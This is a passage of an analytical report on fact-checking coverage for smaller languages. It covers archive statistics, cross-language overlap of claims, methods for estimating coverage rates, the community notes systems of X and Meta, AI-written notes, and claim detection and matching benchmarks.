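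The data cover 51 languages, but 15 of them, each with at least 3,000 claims, make up 93 per cent of the total. The other 36 share about 15,000 claims, an average of roughly 400 each over more than five years, or one or two a week. A language can appear in a worldwide count with this few claims, which have to cover national politics, health scares and doctored videos before any local claims.

*The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models* used a public archive of fact-checks from 454 publishers in 78 languages. Of these publishers, 266 had only one fact-check in the archive, while eight supplied 73 per cent of the total. Archives like this depend on publishers tagging their work correctly, so a site with one entry may have many more untagged. Three of the eight largest publishers, Factly, Fact Crescendo and YouTurn, are Indian, and together they account for about 45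 per cent of the archive. India has few projects for its population, but some of them are among the most productive anywhere, which is another reason to distrust comparisons based only on projects per million people.

Languages without a fact-checker are harder to find, because the lists record only languages that have one. Stewart and colleagues recorded the main language of each IFCN signatory and found 48 languages. English had 59 organisations, while 24 languages had only one each. If one of those 24 organisations closed, no signatory would work mainly in its language.

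Urdu, with more than 200 million speakers, was not the main language of any signatory. Organisations may still check claims in Urdu, because the researchers counted only one language per organisation, and 60.6 per cent of organisations in the IFCN survey publish in more than one (35.8 per cent regularly and 24.8 per cent occasionally). Indian fact-checkers have also answered questions in Urdu. But an organisation that uses Urdu as a second or third language may publish only some of its checks in Urdu, and publish them later.

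For a particular community, the practical approach is to list the languages people there use, look up which projects publish in each, and open each site to see the date of the latest check. The last step takes a few minutes and can show that a listed project has stopped publishing.

### When several organisations check the same claim

A language with few fact-checkers can borrow checks from another language only when the same false claims appear in both. *Lost in translation (2025)*, the largest study of this question, compared 264,487 fact-checks in 95 languages. About 10.3 per cent of the checks, more than 27,000, concerned a claim checked more than once. Of these repeated claims, 32.3 per cent appeared in more than one language. Multiplying the two shares suggests that only about 3 per cent of claims in the archive have a match in another language.

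Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explain the method in an earlier version of the paper. A language model converts each claim into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers in any language. The researchers linked two claims if their similarity was above 0.875, on a scale where identical texts score 1, and treated each group of linked claims as a single claim. They checked the two least similar claims in each of 100 groups by hand and found that 7 of the pairs did not belong together.

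The share of checks classed as repeats depends heavily on the 0.875 threshold. In the earlier version, which used slightly fewer checks, a threshold of 0.8 would have classed about 32 per cent as repeats, and a threshold of 0.9 about 7 per cent. The hand check suggests that the method rarely joins unrelated claims, but it cannot show how many genuine repeats the method missed. The 10 per cent figure is therefore best read as a cautious estimate.

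Other collections show more overlap. In the largest dataset in *MultiClaimNet (2025)*, half of the groups of matching claims contain more than one language. *The False COVID-19 Narratives That Keep Being Debunked (2021)* examined 1,070 cases in which fact-checkers had checked the same pandemic claim more than once. In 627 of them (59 per cent), all other checks of the claim were in a different language. But the pandemic was the same event everywhere, so these claims are close to the most favourable case for borrowing fact-checks.

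Claims about some subjects are much more likely than others to cross languages or be checked more than once. Quelle and colleagues found that "Pfizer" was nearly three times as common in claims that crossed languages as in repeated claims that stayed in one. Words such as "school", "city", "teacher" and "tax" were less than half as common in claims with several checks as in claims with only one. A rumour about a town's school or water supply is therefore the kind that other organisations are least likely to have checked already, and the kind that a place without local reporters most needs to have checked.

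*Lost in translation* found that claims also change more when they cross languages, and that fact-checkers take longer to get to these claims. Claims do not always spread outwards from English speakers. Lai, Toriumi and Yoshida (2023), in *A cross-lingual analysis on the spread of misinformation*, followed false claims on Twitter that the drug ivermectin cures Covid-19, and found that Japanese users often shared the English posts widely before English-speaking users did.

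All of the overlap studies detect that a claim has reached a language only when somebody has checked it in that language. If a hoax spreads from French into a language with no fact-checker, the archive has no second entry for it, and the study counts it as a claim that stayed in French. Overlap is probably higher than these figures suggest, and the undercount should be largest for the languages with the fewest checkers.

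### Do checks in a shared language reach everyone?

Counting by language arguably exaggerates the problem. Many people who speak a smaller language at home also read a national or colonial one. A few strong organisations working in Hindi, French or Swahili might serve them better than dozens of tiny desks that each lose their only editor when a grant ends. On this view, a language's absence from Duke's list often indicates that its speakers are bilingual.

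Some evidence supports this. Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, studied 580 claims that 451 people sent to tiplines run by Ekta, a group of six Indian fact-checking organisations. The claims in English, Hindi and Telugu resembled one another, and some people wrote to the same organisation in more than one language. Stewart and colleagues found that volunteers who write notes on X also draw on checks in other languages. Among notes not written in English that cited a certified fact-checker, 30.6 per cent linked to at least one that publishes mainly in a different language. The share that relied on a check in another language could be lower, because some of those organisations may also publish in the language of the note.

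These people either went looking for a fact-check or already read two languages well enough to use one. The volunteers also restated the finding in their readers' language, which is help that a family reading the original doesn't have.

Often only a small share of people can read the common language. *Factorization of Fact-Checks for Low Resource Indian Languages (2021)* cites the 2011 census as showing that at most 10 per cent of people in India can read English. Hindi reaches far more people, but not in every state. In Mali, as described earlier, fact-checkers write in French, which most people there do not read well.

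The Indian tipline data are more worrying. The elections took place in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and the territory of Puducherry, where the main languages are Assamese, Malayalam, Tamil and Bengali. Ekta's members received some messages in Bengali and Tamil, but only English, Hindi and Telugu passed the researchers' threshold of 100 checked text messages, and none of the three is the main language of any place that voted. People there may have been content to write in English, or the tiplines may have been little known outside their usual audience. The data don't show which, and they cover only text messages from the members that chose to share them.

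Nobody in the study sent claims to more than one organisation. If that is true generally, each tipline serves different people, and those who lose one may not switch to another.

None of this research tested the key claim, that speakers of a smaller language find, understand and believe fact-checks in the shared one. This surely varies from place to place, so an assessor should not assume the same of a bilingual town near the capital and a hill district where only the teachers read the national language. The assessor can find out by measuring the coverage rate directly.

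### Estimating a coverage rate

To estimate a coverage rate, researchers need to sample what circulates in a community, pick out the doubtful claims, and see whether community members can find and read a fact-check of each one.

For public platforms, Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) offers a model for the first two stages. The project collected about 3.3 million posts on five topics from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. It then randomly sampled 500 posts per platform in each country, and professional fact-checkers labelled them. Posts with more views had a higher chance of selection, so the sample reflects what people saw, not just what was posted. The project aimed to measure how common misinformation is. To calculate a coverage rate, researchers would also have to search for existing fact-checks of every post labelled false. A list of topics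 and search words that works in the national language may miss how people discuss the same subjects in another language.

Private messages are harder to sample. For *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers in three countries to donate messages that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times". People who knew the local context sorted the messages, looked for false claims and recorded whether fact-checkers had already checked them.

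| | India | Indonesia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 31 men from one village | 74 university students | 75 people from several regions |
| Viral messages | 604 | 177 | 610 |
| Posts with misinformation | 158 | 53 | 64 |
| Already fact-checked | 60 (38%) | 17 (32%) | 20 (31%) |

About a third of the false posts already had a check somewhere, more than the small number of organisations might suggest. But these figures are upper limits on the coverage rate, because they count any existing check, while the definition requires one that members of the community can find and read. Inside the groups, Garimella and colleagues found at most one correction of a false post in each of the three countries, and no fact-checks in circulation.

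Several other things push the figures up. Each post is counted separately, so an old hoax that arrives four times counts four times, and old hoaxes are the most likely to have been fact-checked. In Indonesia, the researcher identified misinformation partly by consulting a government agency's archive of debunked hoaxes, which made false posts that had already been checked easier to recognise. Messages that have spread widely enough to get WhatsApp's label are also more likely to have been fact-checked than local rumours. The volunteers were also unrepresentative. The Indian group included no women and none of the village's Muslims, although much of the misinformation in the sample was about Muslims.

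Chance matters as well. For a share p from a sample of n claims, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the Indian figure, with p = 0.38 and n = 158, the margin is about 8 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 46 per cent. The Colombian margin is about 11 points. These margins are too wide to distinguish the three countries, and the real margins are wider because many messages came from the same few volunteers. A 5-point margin for a share of around 30 per cent requires more than 300 doubtful claims, which a single district is unlikely to produce in a month. A smaller sample can still distinguish a community where almost no claims are checked from one where half are.

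An assessor working on a smaller scale could ask 20 or 30 residents, of different ages and from each language group, to pass on every doubtful claim they hear for a month, including those from the market and the radio. For each claim, the assessor records whether a check exists in the local language, the shared language or both, and how many days each check took to appear. A few residents who have not seen the checks then try to find and explain them on their own phones. Comparing the number of checks in the shared language with the number that residents can find and explain is a direct test of the argument in the previous part.

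The residents will not hear everything, so the assessor can use a tipline as a second list to get some idea of what they missed. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms (2021)* compared messages sent to an Indian tipline with those in public WhatsApp groups during the 2019 election. Of 257 clusters of similar tipline messages containing claims, 93 per cent matched a message in the public groups. Neither source was a complete record of what was circulating.

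A technique that biologists use to count fish in a lake can give a rough total of doubtful claims from two lists. Suppose that residents report 30 doubtful claims in a month, the tipline receives 20 from the same district, and 12 appear on both lists. The tipline received 12 of the residents' 30 claims, or 40 per cent, so its 20 claims are probably about 40 per cent of all doubtful claims in the district, and the estimated total is 20/0.4 = 50. The lists together contain 38 different claims, so about 12 are on neither list. If residents can find and read checks for 10 of the 38 and for none of the missing 12, counting the missing claims lowers the coverage rate from 26 per cent to 20 per cent.

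The method assumes that a claim's chance of appearing on one list is unrelated to its chance of appearing on the other. But in the Indian study, messages shared more often in public groups were also much more likely to reach the tipline. Because popular claims turn up on both lists and obscure ones on neither, the true total is probably above 50 and the coverage rate below 20 per cent.

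## Whether community notes reach the places without fact-checkers

Community notes give people in places without a fact-checking organisation a way to publish their own checks, if they are willing to work unpaid. Twitter, now X, began testing notes in the United States in January 2021 and opened the scheme to users everywhere in September 2024. Meta has run its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the US since 2025.

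Notes that do appear seem to work. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who run the scheme at X, cites studies in which 97 per cent of the notes examined on Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate and reposts of a misleading post fell by 46 per cent after a note went up. How much notes help a particular community depends on whether the false claims it sees get them. A rumour that spreads through WhatsApp, like the one about the reservoir, will not get one.

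### How a note comes to be published

New contributors on X can only rate notes. Once their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict, they can write notes of their own, usually a sentence or two with a link to a source. Other contributors then rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 and 0.

A simple majority would let the larger political camp publish whatever it liked. X instead estimates how much of a note's support comes from raters who share its viewpoint, and publishes the note only if enough support remains after subtracting that. The basic formula, as set out by Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, predicts the rating r that user u will give note n:

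r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average tendency of all ratings, and i_u is higher for generous raters. The terms f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line that runs roughly from the political left to the political right. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint, and it mainly determines whether the note is published. The algorithm estimates all these values together from who agreed with whom on past notes, without any data on who is on the left or the right.

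Suppose that μ is 0.2, every i_u is zero, all raters are at −1 or +1, and X publishes notes with an i_n of at least 0.40.

| Note | Raters at −1 | Raters at +1 | i_n | f_n | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 raters, all "not helpful" | 90 raters, all "helpful" | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |
| B | average rating 0.7 | average rating 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.05 | Yes |
| C | none | 8 raters, all "helpful" | 0.13 | 0.67 | No |

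For note A, the formula gives 0.2 + i_n + 0.5 = 1 for raters on one side and 0.2 + i_n − 0.5 = 0 for raters on the other, so i_n is 0.30. Note A fails even though 90 per cent of its raters liked it. Note B has lower ratings from its own side but passes easily.

Note C resembles what a small community might produce. Its ratings determine only that i_n and f_n add up to about 0.8, not how to divide that total. The algorithm divides it by applying a small penalty to large values, which is five times as heavy for i_n as for f_n. The total penalty is lowest when f_n is five times as large as i_n, so the algorithm treats nearly all the support as partisan. As a result, eight people who agree with one another cannot get a note published, even if they are all correct.

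The full system uses several versions of this model, along with other filters. Miller and colleagues report that in practice a note needs about 10 ratings before X will publish it and about 5 before X will reject it. In June 2026, 54 per cent of the notes still without a verdict had fewer than 10 ratings.

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings from about 1.07 million raters and found that it needs more than one line of disagreement. A second, largely separate line seems to reflect how much people trust institutions such as health agencies and official statistics. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided raters politically, X published 71.5 per cent of those that also caused little division on this second line, but 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. But in a place where people mainly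 disagree about whether to believe government ministries, a correct note that cites one could well go unpublished.

### Why small languages get few notes

A small language community has fewer people to write notes and fewer to rate them, and the two shortages reinforce each other. Contributors earn the right to write notes by helping other people's notes reach a verdict, so someone who reads only a language in which notes seldom reach one may never earn it. X also fixes most notes' status after two weeks, which leaves a small group of raters little time to reach a verdict.

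The small community's ratings may also have little connection with anyone else's. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) found 103 languages in the notes and that contributors mostly stay within one language. The algorithm can compare two raters' viewpoints only if they have rated some of the same notes or are linked through others who have. If few people rate notes in both Greek and English, the many English ratings help little in working out which Greek raters usually disagree.

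X tries to compensate with separate models for non-English groups and newly added countries, which make it easier for notes to get published. Stewart and colleagues examined 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025 and concluded that this help stops working at around 100 notes per language. Of the 48 languages below that level, 42 had no published notes at all. Somali, Armenian and Macedonian had one written note each in ten months. (The researchers identified languages with software, which is least reliable for the rarest ones.)

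Andreou and Sirivianos used newer data, from June 2026, to test whether the publication rule itself treats small languages worse. X published 7.76 per cent of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85 per cent of all notes. When they compared notes with similar numbers of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68 per cent, and among the languages they examined only Hindi stayed below the global rate. They conclude that the problem is mostly a shortage of ratings. If so, recruiting a few hundred active raters would help a small language more than changing the formula. But notes that attract many ratings tend to be on widely seen posts, so the result is weaker evidence about notes on a rumour that only one town has heard.

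### Where notes add to professional checks

The published notes are concentrated in a few languages. In *CommunityFact*, a test of AI models built from community notes, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) found that English, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish and French accounted for 90.1 per cent of the helpful notes written in 2025, excluding notes about images and video.

The table below compares Stewart and colleagues' counts of notes in each language with the number of professional checks in Guo, Ye and colleagues' data for January 2019 to April 2024. The monthly figures are simple averages.

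| Language | Note writers | Notes written in ten months | Share published | Notes published per month | Professional checks per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 104,852 | 413,950 | 7.8% | 3,230 | 1,060 |
| Spanish | 18,802 | 62,753 | 9.2% | 570 | 360 |
| Polish | 1,357 | 5,523 | 5.8% | 32 | 90 |
| Arabic | 896 | 2,269 | 7.3% | 16 | 460 |
| Hindi | not given | 391 | about 7% (assumed) | about 3 | 250 |

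The assumed rate for Hindi is the average for languages with between 100 and 999 notes. The comparison favors notes, because one professional check can answer hundreds of copies of a post, while each note appears under only one. Even so, notes add very little in Arabic and Hindi. They add most in English and Spanish, which already have many fact-checkers.

The number of speakers does not explain the pattern. X has many users in India, yet Stewart and colleagues found 111 notes in Urdu, 96 in Tamil and 4 in Telugu. India joined the scheme only in April 2024, so its numbers may have grown since. But Israel and several Arabic-speaking countries joined at the same time, and Hebrew had more than twice as many notes as Arabic. Serbian is the most encouraging case. Its 494 writers produced only 1,818 notes, but X published 24 per cent of them, the highest rate of any language with more than 1,000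 notes. A small group can evidently get a relatively high share of its notes published, though the study doesn't show why this one did.

Volunteers also depend somewhat on professionals. Only 3.2 per cent of notes cited an IFCN-certified organisation, but X published 12.7 per cent of those, compared with 8.1 per cent of the rest. Part of the gap may be because claims that professionals have already checked are easier to settle. None of the 111 Urdu notes cited a certified organisation. No IFCN signatory works mainly in Urdu, so volunteers have little professional material in the language to use.

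### Which false posts get a note

Even in English, most of the posts that professionals choose to check get no community note. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, an analysis for the news site Indicator, Mantzarlis (2026) looked up posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Notes appeared on 20.5 per cent of those on X and 3.0 per cent of those on Instagram. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York.

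Meta replied that on a given day notes now label twice as many posts as its former fact-checking programme did in the United States. Both statements can be true, because the total number of labelled posts can grow even if few of them are posts that fact-checkers would have chosen. Suppose fact-checkers used to label 100 posts a day and volunteers now label 200. If only 3 of those 200 are among the 100 that fact-checkers would have chosen, the number of labelled posts has doubled, but notes cover only 3 per cent of the fact-checkers' choices.

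Data from X suggest how the choices might differ. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street, found that X published 5.7 per cent of human-written notes on political subjects and 11.2 per cent of those on celebrities and entertainment. Political notes have more difficulty meeting the requirement that opponents agree. A report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, cited by Stewart and colleagues, found that 74 per cent of accurate notes on election misinformation never appeared. Angie Holan of the IFCN told Indicator she worried that the most polarising claims would go without notes. Professional fact-checkers have their own biases in choosing claims, so a low match with AFP doesn't prove that volunteers chose badly, though it does mean that notes aren't doing the same job as AFP's fact-checks.

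Under the fact-checking programme, Meta's software also finds duplicates of a checked post and labels them automatically, whereas every copy needs its own community note. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that Meta reported about 49 million labelled items in the European Union in 2025, or about 135,000 a day, and about 50,000 notes in the United States in a year and a half, or about 90 a day. Mündges has coordinated the European association of fact-checkers and so has a stake in the argument, but the figures are Meta's own. Because the gap between the two rates is so wide, Meta's "twice as many" probably compares notes only with posts that fact-checkers reviewed themselves, excluding the copies.

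A note also has less effect than a "false" rating did, because the rating reduced the number of people who saw the post and a note does not. American notes do not appear to users in other countries, and Meta discourages fact-checkers elsewhere from labelling posts by foreign publishers. A false American post can therefore reach users in Kenya or Peru with neither a note nor a fact-checker's label.

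### Meta's test in Latin America

On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing community notes in all 16 Spanish-speaking countries of the American mainland. Residents can sign up as contributors, but the public will not see notes during the test, and professional fact-checking continues for now. According to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026), the company hopes notes will become its standard way of adding context. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025.

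The entry requirements are modest. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), which described the American version, lists a minimum age of 18, an account in good standing that is at least six months old, and a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Meta then admits people at random from a waiting list.

It is hard to predict how many notes the test could produce. In the United States, 1.4 million contributors have produced about 50,000 notes, or one for every 28 contributors. At that rate, a small country with 20,000 contributors would get about 700 notes in a year and a half, or 40 a month across three platforms. The test has an advantage in Spanish that it would lack in Greek or Hindi, because raters in Mexico can judge notes from Honduras if Meta pools them. But a Mexican rater is unlikely to know whether a school in Honduras has closed. The test also does little for the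 millions of people in Guatemala, Peru, Bolivia and Paraguay who mainly speak Mayan languages, Quechua, Aymara or Guaraní.

Fact-checkers object less to notes than to losing the existing programme, which includes 14 organisations in the region. LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 Latin American fact-checkers, asked Meta to use notes to complement independent checking. Reta (2026), in *Checagem profissional de conteúdo nas redes vive crise na América Latina*, reported researchers' fears that misinformation would spread faster and that volunteers would not follow professional standards. One interviewee, Marco Benalcázar of Ecuador's National Polytechnic School, thought it was good in principle for a community to help provide context. Meta left out Brazil, its largest market in the region. Ivan Paganotti of the University of São Paulo suggested that Brazil's stronger regulation of platforms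 might lead Meta to decide differently there.

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, responded the next day. Its *Statement on Meta’s Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026) praised the decision to test first. But it repeated an earlier warning that notes could contribute to harm under repressive governments, in high-risk elections, or where organised disinformation is widespread, and said that some of the 16 countries meet these conditions. The Board asked Meta to base any launch on an analysis of each country's risks, and said it had not yet received the criteria. It also asked Meta, before expanding, to release information on how notes perform in the United States. Finally, it asked Meta not to treat the success of notes as a reason to end fact-checking, because the two serve different purposes and notes often rely on fact-checks.

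The Board's point about reliance is weaker for Spanish than for some languages, because X published 10.8 per cent of the Spanish notes that cited a certified fact-checker, only slightly more than the 9.2 per cent it published of all Spanish notes. A more serious problem seems to be that, as Mündges observes, Meta has not said what result would persuade it to keep professional fact-checking in any of the 16 countries. Meta could set a minimum share of viral false posts that must receive a note within a day, but it cannot measure how people respond to notes in a test where the public sees none.

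### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has allowed software to write notes, which removes one of the two shortages, that of note writers. Anyone can apply to run an AI note writer if their X account has a verified email address and phone number and is not already a contributor. Applicants must sign up for X's developer tools and pass three automatic checks on their 50 latest trial notes. At least 95 per cent of the notes must have working links, at least 98 per cent must be free of abuse, and enough of them must score well on a model that predicts whether people will find a note helpful. Of the 65 accounts that had started the process by the time of Miller and colleagues' study, 32 had submitted notes for rating, and 19 were still active.

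X then sets each writer's daily limit according to its results. A writer's score is the number of its notes published minus the number rejected, divided by the total. A writer with 15 notes published and 5 rejected out of 100 scores 10 per cent and can submit 50 notes a day. A score of 20 per cent raises the limit to 500. Software cannot rate notes, so people still decide which ones appear.

AI's share of published notes has risen quickly. Indicator put it at 11 per cent in December 2025 and about 18 per cent in early January. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI writers produced 50.3 per cent of all visible notes. In June, a single system accounted for 52 per cent. This was the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built with Grok models at SpaceXAI, the company behind X. Daily published notes were 86 per cent higher in September 2026 than just before AI writers arrived.

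AI notes cover many posts that human notes do not. In June, 42 per cent of the posts with a published note had only AI notes, and 30 per cent had only human notes. Some people might have written their own notes if an AI had not done so first, so the share of posts that have a note because of AI is probably smaller than 42 per cent.

Raters have generally liked AI notes. R Street compared AI notes written between September 2025 and March 2026 with human notes from the same months.

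| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rejected | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Published, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per published note | 304 | 908 |
| "Not needed", among reasons for unhelpful ratings | 50.6% | 42.4% |

The last row points to the main weakness of the AI notes. Some rejected notes corrected jokes or checked a detail irrelevant to the post's main point. Raters more often praised AI notes for addressing the claim directly and citing good sources.

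Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X and got a less favourable result, with 13.1 per cent of its notes published against 18.0 per cent of the human notes in their comparison. Those human notes were published at twice the average rate in R Street's data, presumably because they were on posts that attracted many raters. The AI writer also submitted its notes later, so they received fewer ratings. X rejected 1.1 per cent of its notes, compared with 4.1 per cent of the human ones.

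Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is not quite the same as whether it is true. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that an AI-written note about the "No Kings" protests in the United States made a false claim, and that people shared screenshots of it before raters had finished judging it.

There is little evidence on which languages AI notes serve. Indicator found that the languages AI note writers use depend on how their operators set them up. The Community Writer is instructed to write in the post's language, but Miller and colleagues report its results by topic, not by language. A post can reach X's largest list of candidates after just one user asks, for example, whether Grok thinks it is true, so even a small community could get its posts considered. The Community Writer then filters the list with a model that predicts which posts will end up with a published note, and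 17 per cent pass. The model's inputs include the post's language and the attention it has received, so if notes in Tamil have rarely collected enough ratings, the model may learn to skip posts in Tamil. Nobody has tested this, but the filter is meant to save raters' time by skipping posts whose notes are unlikely to be published.

X's quota rule is more lenient. Its calculation over the past 14 days leaves out notes that have fewer than 10 ratings and no verdict, so an operator writing in Tamil would lose little quota over notes that few people rated. A university or newsroom could run a note writer for one neglected language under that rule. It would still need sources to cite and raters who read the language and disagree about other things. R Street found that AI notes link heavily to Reuters, the BBC and established fact-checkers, which seldom cover a small district.

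X publishes its notes and ratings, so anyone can count how many notes in a particular language got at least 10 ratings last month. If hardly any did, the language has too few raters, and adding note writers, human or AI, will not help until it has more raters.

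## Spotting claims and matching them to earlier checks

Fact-checking organisations have taken up AI quickly, mostly for work they do before they reach a verdict. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 53.3 per cent had built AI tools into their work by the end of 2025, and another 27.7 per cent had tested some without adopting them. The share using none was 5.1 per cent, down from 20 per cent a year earlier. Research and information gathering was the most common use (77.4 per cent), followed by translation (55.5 per cent).

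In the early steps of fact-checking, claim detection tools pick out statements worth checking, and claim matching tools look for existing checks of the same claim. The survey had no questions that named either kind of tool, so it doesn't measure how common they are.

Cost was a barrier for 48.9 per cent of organisations, and poor support for languages other than English was a barrier for 36.5 per cent. The language figure probably understates the problem, because organisations that work in English have little reason to mention it. If about 32 per cent of the surveyed organisations work mainly in English, as on Stewart and colleagues' list, and only the others reported the problem, it would affect about 54 per cent of those others. Few organisations can solve it themselves. Cuartielles (2026) found that only 7 of 19 organisations had developed their own AI tools, and that limited funding and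 insecure jobs held back the use of AI.

### Picking out claims worth checking

Suppose a minister gives an hour-long speech. Claim detection software transcribes it, splits the text into sentences and scores each one on whether it makes a checkable claim, using a model trained on sentences people have labelled. "Thank you all for coming" should score near zero. "Our best years are ahead" should also score low, because no record could confirm or refute it. "Unemployment has halved since we took office" should rank near the top. A fact-checker then uses the ranked list to decide what to check.

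Claim-spotting tools save fact-checkers time on reading and listening. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, supplies its tools to more than 40 organisations and processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. Divided evenly, that is about 8,000 sentences per organisation, which would take one person more than eleven hours to read at five seconds per sentence. According to an International Fact-Checking Network newsletter, the system covers headlines, broadcasts and social media, and flags the claims most likely to mislead or cause harm.

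Moving such a system to a new language takes work. *Entity-aware Cross-lingual Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2025) presented a detector meant to work across languages. The researchers found no earlier model of that kind to compare it with, so they adapted general-purpose language models for the comparison. Full Fact's Arabic version needed local fact-checkers to label sentences and review the results, in Modern Standard Arabic and in regional dialects. If a language has only one fact-checking organisation, that organisation may have nobody to spare for this.

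Detection also works only on material the software can reach, which excludes private WhatsApp groups like those that carried the reservoir rumour.

### How matching works

Matching is useful because false claims return. Full Fact calls the most persistent ones "zombie" claims. One of its examples from 2025 confuses the number of people on the National Health Service waiting list with the number of cases.

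The older way to search an archive is to count shared words. This works tolerably within one language, but a post in Hindi and a fact-check in English share almost no words. Newer systems compare meanings, using the same kind of number lists, called vectors, with which Quelle and colleagues found repeated claims. They compute a vector once for every stored fact-check and one for each new post, then rank the fact-checks by cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way:

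similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, the first measuring how much a text concerns water supply and the second how much it concerns poisoning. The post about the reservoir is at (0.8, 0.6). The archive contains a check of a hoax about poisoned bottled water, at (0.6, 0.8), and a check of a claim about the cost of a dam, at (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so dividing by their lengths changes nothing.

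| Stored fact-check | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned bottled water, (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Cost of a dam, (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |

The bottled-water check ranks first, and its score is above the 0.875 that Quelle and colleagues required before treating two claims as the same. But it doesn't answer a question about the reservoir, so a person or a language model has to read both texts and check whether they match.

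Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with a meaning as clear as "water supply". General-purpose models also sometimes separate texts that need the same fact-check. In *Claim2Vec*, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) describe a widely used model that split versions of a single claim into three groups. This was partly because some versions mentioned a "heart attack" and others "heart poison", and partly because some were in Serbo-Croatian and the rest in Spanish or English.

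They retrained that model on 28,000 pairs of matching claims. Each training step takes 32 pairs, moves the two claims in each pair closer together and pushes them away from the claims in the other pairs. The average similarity of matching pairs rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, but that of non-matching pairs fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which makes the two easier to tell apart. Groups of claims in several languages benefited most. The training claims were mainly about global politics and the test claims mainly about Covid-19, so the gain may be smaller for village rumours.

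### How often the search finds the right check

Researchers usually grade the search by "success at 10", the share of posts for which at least one correct fact-check appears among the first ten results. A system that does this for 430 of 500 posts scores 0.86, though someone still has to look through the ten results for each post.

Most of the evidence comes from MultiClaim, a collection that Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval*. It has 205,751 fact-checks in 39 languages and 28,092 social media posts in 27 languages. Professional fact-checkers made the 31,305 links between them. The best method in 2023 scored 0.83 when the post and the fact-check were in the same language and 0.56 when the languages differed.

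Two years later the scores were much higher. Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 7*, describe a competition on an enlarged version of the data. The winning team averaged 0.960 across ten languages in the same-language part and 0.859 in the part that mixed languages. Its same-language results were:

| Language | Fact-checks searched | Success at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 145,287 | 0.916 |
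| Portuguese | 32,598 | 0.926 |
| Spanish | 25,440 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 21,153 | 0.986 |
| Turkish | 12,536 | 0.948 |
| Polish | 8,796 | 0.926 |
| German | 7,485 | 0.958 |
| French | 6,316 | 0.972 |
| Malay | 686 | 1.000 |
| Thai | 583 | 0.995 |

Malay and Thai score highest largely because they had so few fact-checks to search. Picking the right check out of 583 is far easier than picking it out of 145,287, so a near-perfect score can mean that a language has hardly any fact-checks. It is fairer to compare languages with archives of similar size. Polish scored three to five points below German and French, and Turkish scored four points below Arabic, although the Arabic archive was larger. Teams had no Polish or Turkish examples to train on, and Peng and colleagues concluded that unfamiliar languages remain a serious difficulty.

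The winner's 0.859 for mixed languages is probably too high as a measure of cross-language matching. To stop teams from ignoring fact-checks in the post's own language, the organisers included some same-language pairs, which make up 36 per cent of that part of the test. If the winner did as well on those as elsewhere, its score on cross-language pairs would be about 0.80. Another 44 per cent of the pairs match a Hindi post to an English fact-check, so the result is a better guide to Hindi-to-English matching than to matching between, for example, French and Bambara.

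The organisers also left out languages with fewer than 500 linked pairs in the original data, a rule that excludes the languages with the least fact-checking. Arabic was the only language native to Africa in the competition.

A search for earlier checks looks more accurate when it is judged on its first ten results than on its top result alone. In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2026) tested one standard model on MultiClaim. The model ranked a correct check first for 38.8 per cent of posts, in the top three for 63.4 per cent and in the top ten for 82.9 per cent. A fact-checker can skim ten headlines in a minute, but a member of the public who receives only the top result would usually get the wrong one.

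Those figures somewhat understate performance, because many correct matches in MultiClaim are not linked in the data. Pikuliak and colleagues checked the results for 87 posts by hand and found 719 correct matches, of which only 96 were already linked. Counting the extra matches raised success at 10 for their best ready-made method from 0.70 to 0.93 on those posts. Some of the top-ranked answers counted as wrong in the 2026 study may also have been right.

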